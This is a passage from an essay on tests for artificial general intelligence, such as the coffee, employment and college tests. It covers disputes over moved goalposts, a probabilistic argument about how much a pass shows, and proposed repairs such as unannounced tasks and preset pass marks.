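| **Mental** | University entrance exam in Tokyo: a higher mark than any applicant | Work by Epoch AI's staff: never good enough to accept |
| **Physical** | Espresso on a familiar machine: reliable | Coffee in a stranger's home: not yet done |

Machines succeed at the two closed tasks but fail at the two open-ended ones. Coursework and making coffee differ in openness as well as in how much physical skill they require, so openness may account for part of the difference attributed to Moravec's observation, though four examples are too few to show how much.

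A machine that passes a test further up Muehlhauser's list can't be assumed to pass those below it. We routinely make that kind of assumption about people, such as when we take it for granted that an engineering graduate can find a kitchen.

### Who moved the goalposts

Some people who are impressed by AI complain that whenever a machine passes a test, critics say the test didn't require intelligence after all. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes this as a cycle that repeats because we think of intelligence as mysterious. Once engineers have solved a problem in a way we can understand, we decide that it never required intelligence.

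The usual reply is that each test was only a stand-in for a broader ability. *The New Turing Tests* (Pavlus, 2017) describes four replacements for Turing's test, one of which used sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In one example, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it, and the machine has to say who "they" are. The questions were meant to test common sense. When language models learned to answer most of them within a few years, it was reasonable to ask whether the models had common sense or had found another way to the answer.

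A critic who discovers a shortcut is right to raise P(pass | narrow), the probability that a narrow system passes. This lowers the likelihood ratio, so the pass becomes weaker evidence of general ability. But the critic has to identify the shortcut. Someone who discounts every pass without finding one is acting as if the prior odds of general ability were zero, and should say so.

Whether it is fair to complain when a proposer rejects a machine that passes also depends on what the proposer claimed for the test. Hall called the coffee test a *pons asinorum*, a first hurdle, but in the same report for the Foresight Institute he claimed that it covered most of what AI then lacked in general intelligence, so he couldn't easily dismiss a robot that passed. Nilsson claimed only that failing his test ruled out human-level AI. Goertzel made the strongest commitment when he said he would accept a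 robot with a degree as an AGI, and the complaint would be fair if a robot earned one on his terms and he then changed his mind. Muehlhauser told MIRI's readers in 2013 that the employment test would do for now, and that he expected to pick a new working definition within 20 years as AGI came closer.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that enthusiasts have changed the definition too, from flexible competence in unfamiliar situations to good scores on benchmarks or a large share of paid work. There is some truth in this, since Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition covers all possible environments. But Nilsson proposed the economic version in 2005, so it isn't a recent invention for commercial purposes.

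### Which repairs would help most

Rohrer's *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* lists seven properties of a good test. Doing well on it should mean solving the right problem (fitness) and require a wide range of abilities (breadth). The test should give a number instead of a pass or fail (specificity), work for both crude and advanced systems (range), be cheap to run, be simple to describe, and reward results without favouring any method (task focus).

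The coffee test is simple, which is probably why people remember it, but it has little breadth and gives no numerical score. The employment test has breadth and range, and its score is a fraction, but it would be very expensive to run. The college test is cheaper to mark because universities already employ examiners, but a trial takes years. The furniture test has most of the coffee test's faults and is easier to prepare for.

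In 2005 the computer scientist Paul Cohen, whom Laird and colleagues cite, made a related complaint that Turing's test has no series of smaller challenges leading up to it. Robot football has such a series. The first teams played on table-tennis tables, and the organisers have made the rules harder ever since, aiming for robots to beat the human world champions one day. A coffee test could likewise start with an unfamiliar machine on a tidy worktop and end with the full protocol.

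Neither list of criteria was written with today's models in mind, and four repairs would do different amounts of good.

Marcus told Nautilus that machines might one day compete in a "Turing Decathlon". Requiring one system to pass every test excludes a system with a single specialty, but it is only a modest safeguard against a bundle of specialists. Suppose a system must pass four tests with independent results, and each test has a shortcut. Using the invented figures for such a test, a general system passes each one 80 percent of the time and a narrow system 60 percent. The general system then passes all four 41 percent of the time, and the bundle 13 percent. Because the general system is only 3.2 times as likely to pass them all, doing so raises the probability that a system is general from an assumed 10 percent to 26 percent.

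**Unseen settings and unannounced tasks.** Suppose the test adds one task that the developers didn't know about, and the general system still manages it 80 percent of the time but the bundle only 5 percent. That task has a ratio of 16 and raises the chance to 85 percent. In a similar scenario in the roadmap by Adams and colleagues, a system has to learn video games that its developers hadn't heard of before the competition, using only the picture, the sound and the controls. Of the four repairs, this one would probably help most, and it takes little effort.

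Limits on preparation address Chollet's complaint directly, but they are hard to enforce. Nobody can remove the textbooks from a model that has already trained on them, and companies seldom disclose what their training data contain. In practice, the tester has to use newly created material, such as an invented legal code, and score how much the model improves, as Wang recommends. Measuring improvement takes time, and Laird and colleagues point out that trials lasting weeks or months are extremely hard to run and to repeat.

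Setting the pass mark before a test would prevent many arguments about whether the standard had been changed afterwards, but it does much less to separate narrow systems from general ones. A high mark can make that separation worse, because specialised systems are usually the best at their own tasks. If packing required 98 percent accuracy, Amazon's fixed warehouse arm would pass and a humanoid at 95 percent would fail, even though the humanoid is more likely to be able to learn another job. Rohrer would keep the range of tasks wide from the start and raise the standard gradually.

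Somebody independent should also choose the tasks. Rohrer admits that researchers may be tempted to favour benchmarks that suit their own systems.

The coffee test could be extended, within a single afternoon, to include a second job that the robot has not prepared for. Once the robot has served the coffee, the householder would draw the job from a sealed list, perhaps repotting a plant or mending a bicycle puncture, and show the robot how to do it if necessary, as they would show a ten-year-old. A robot trained only for kitchen work would fail the second job.
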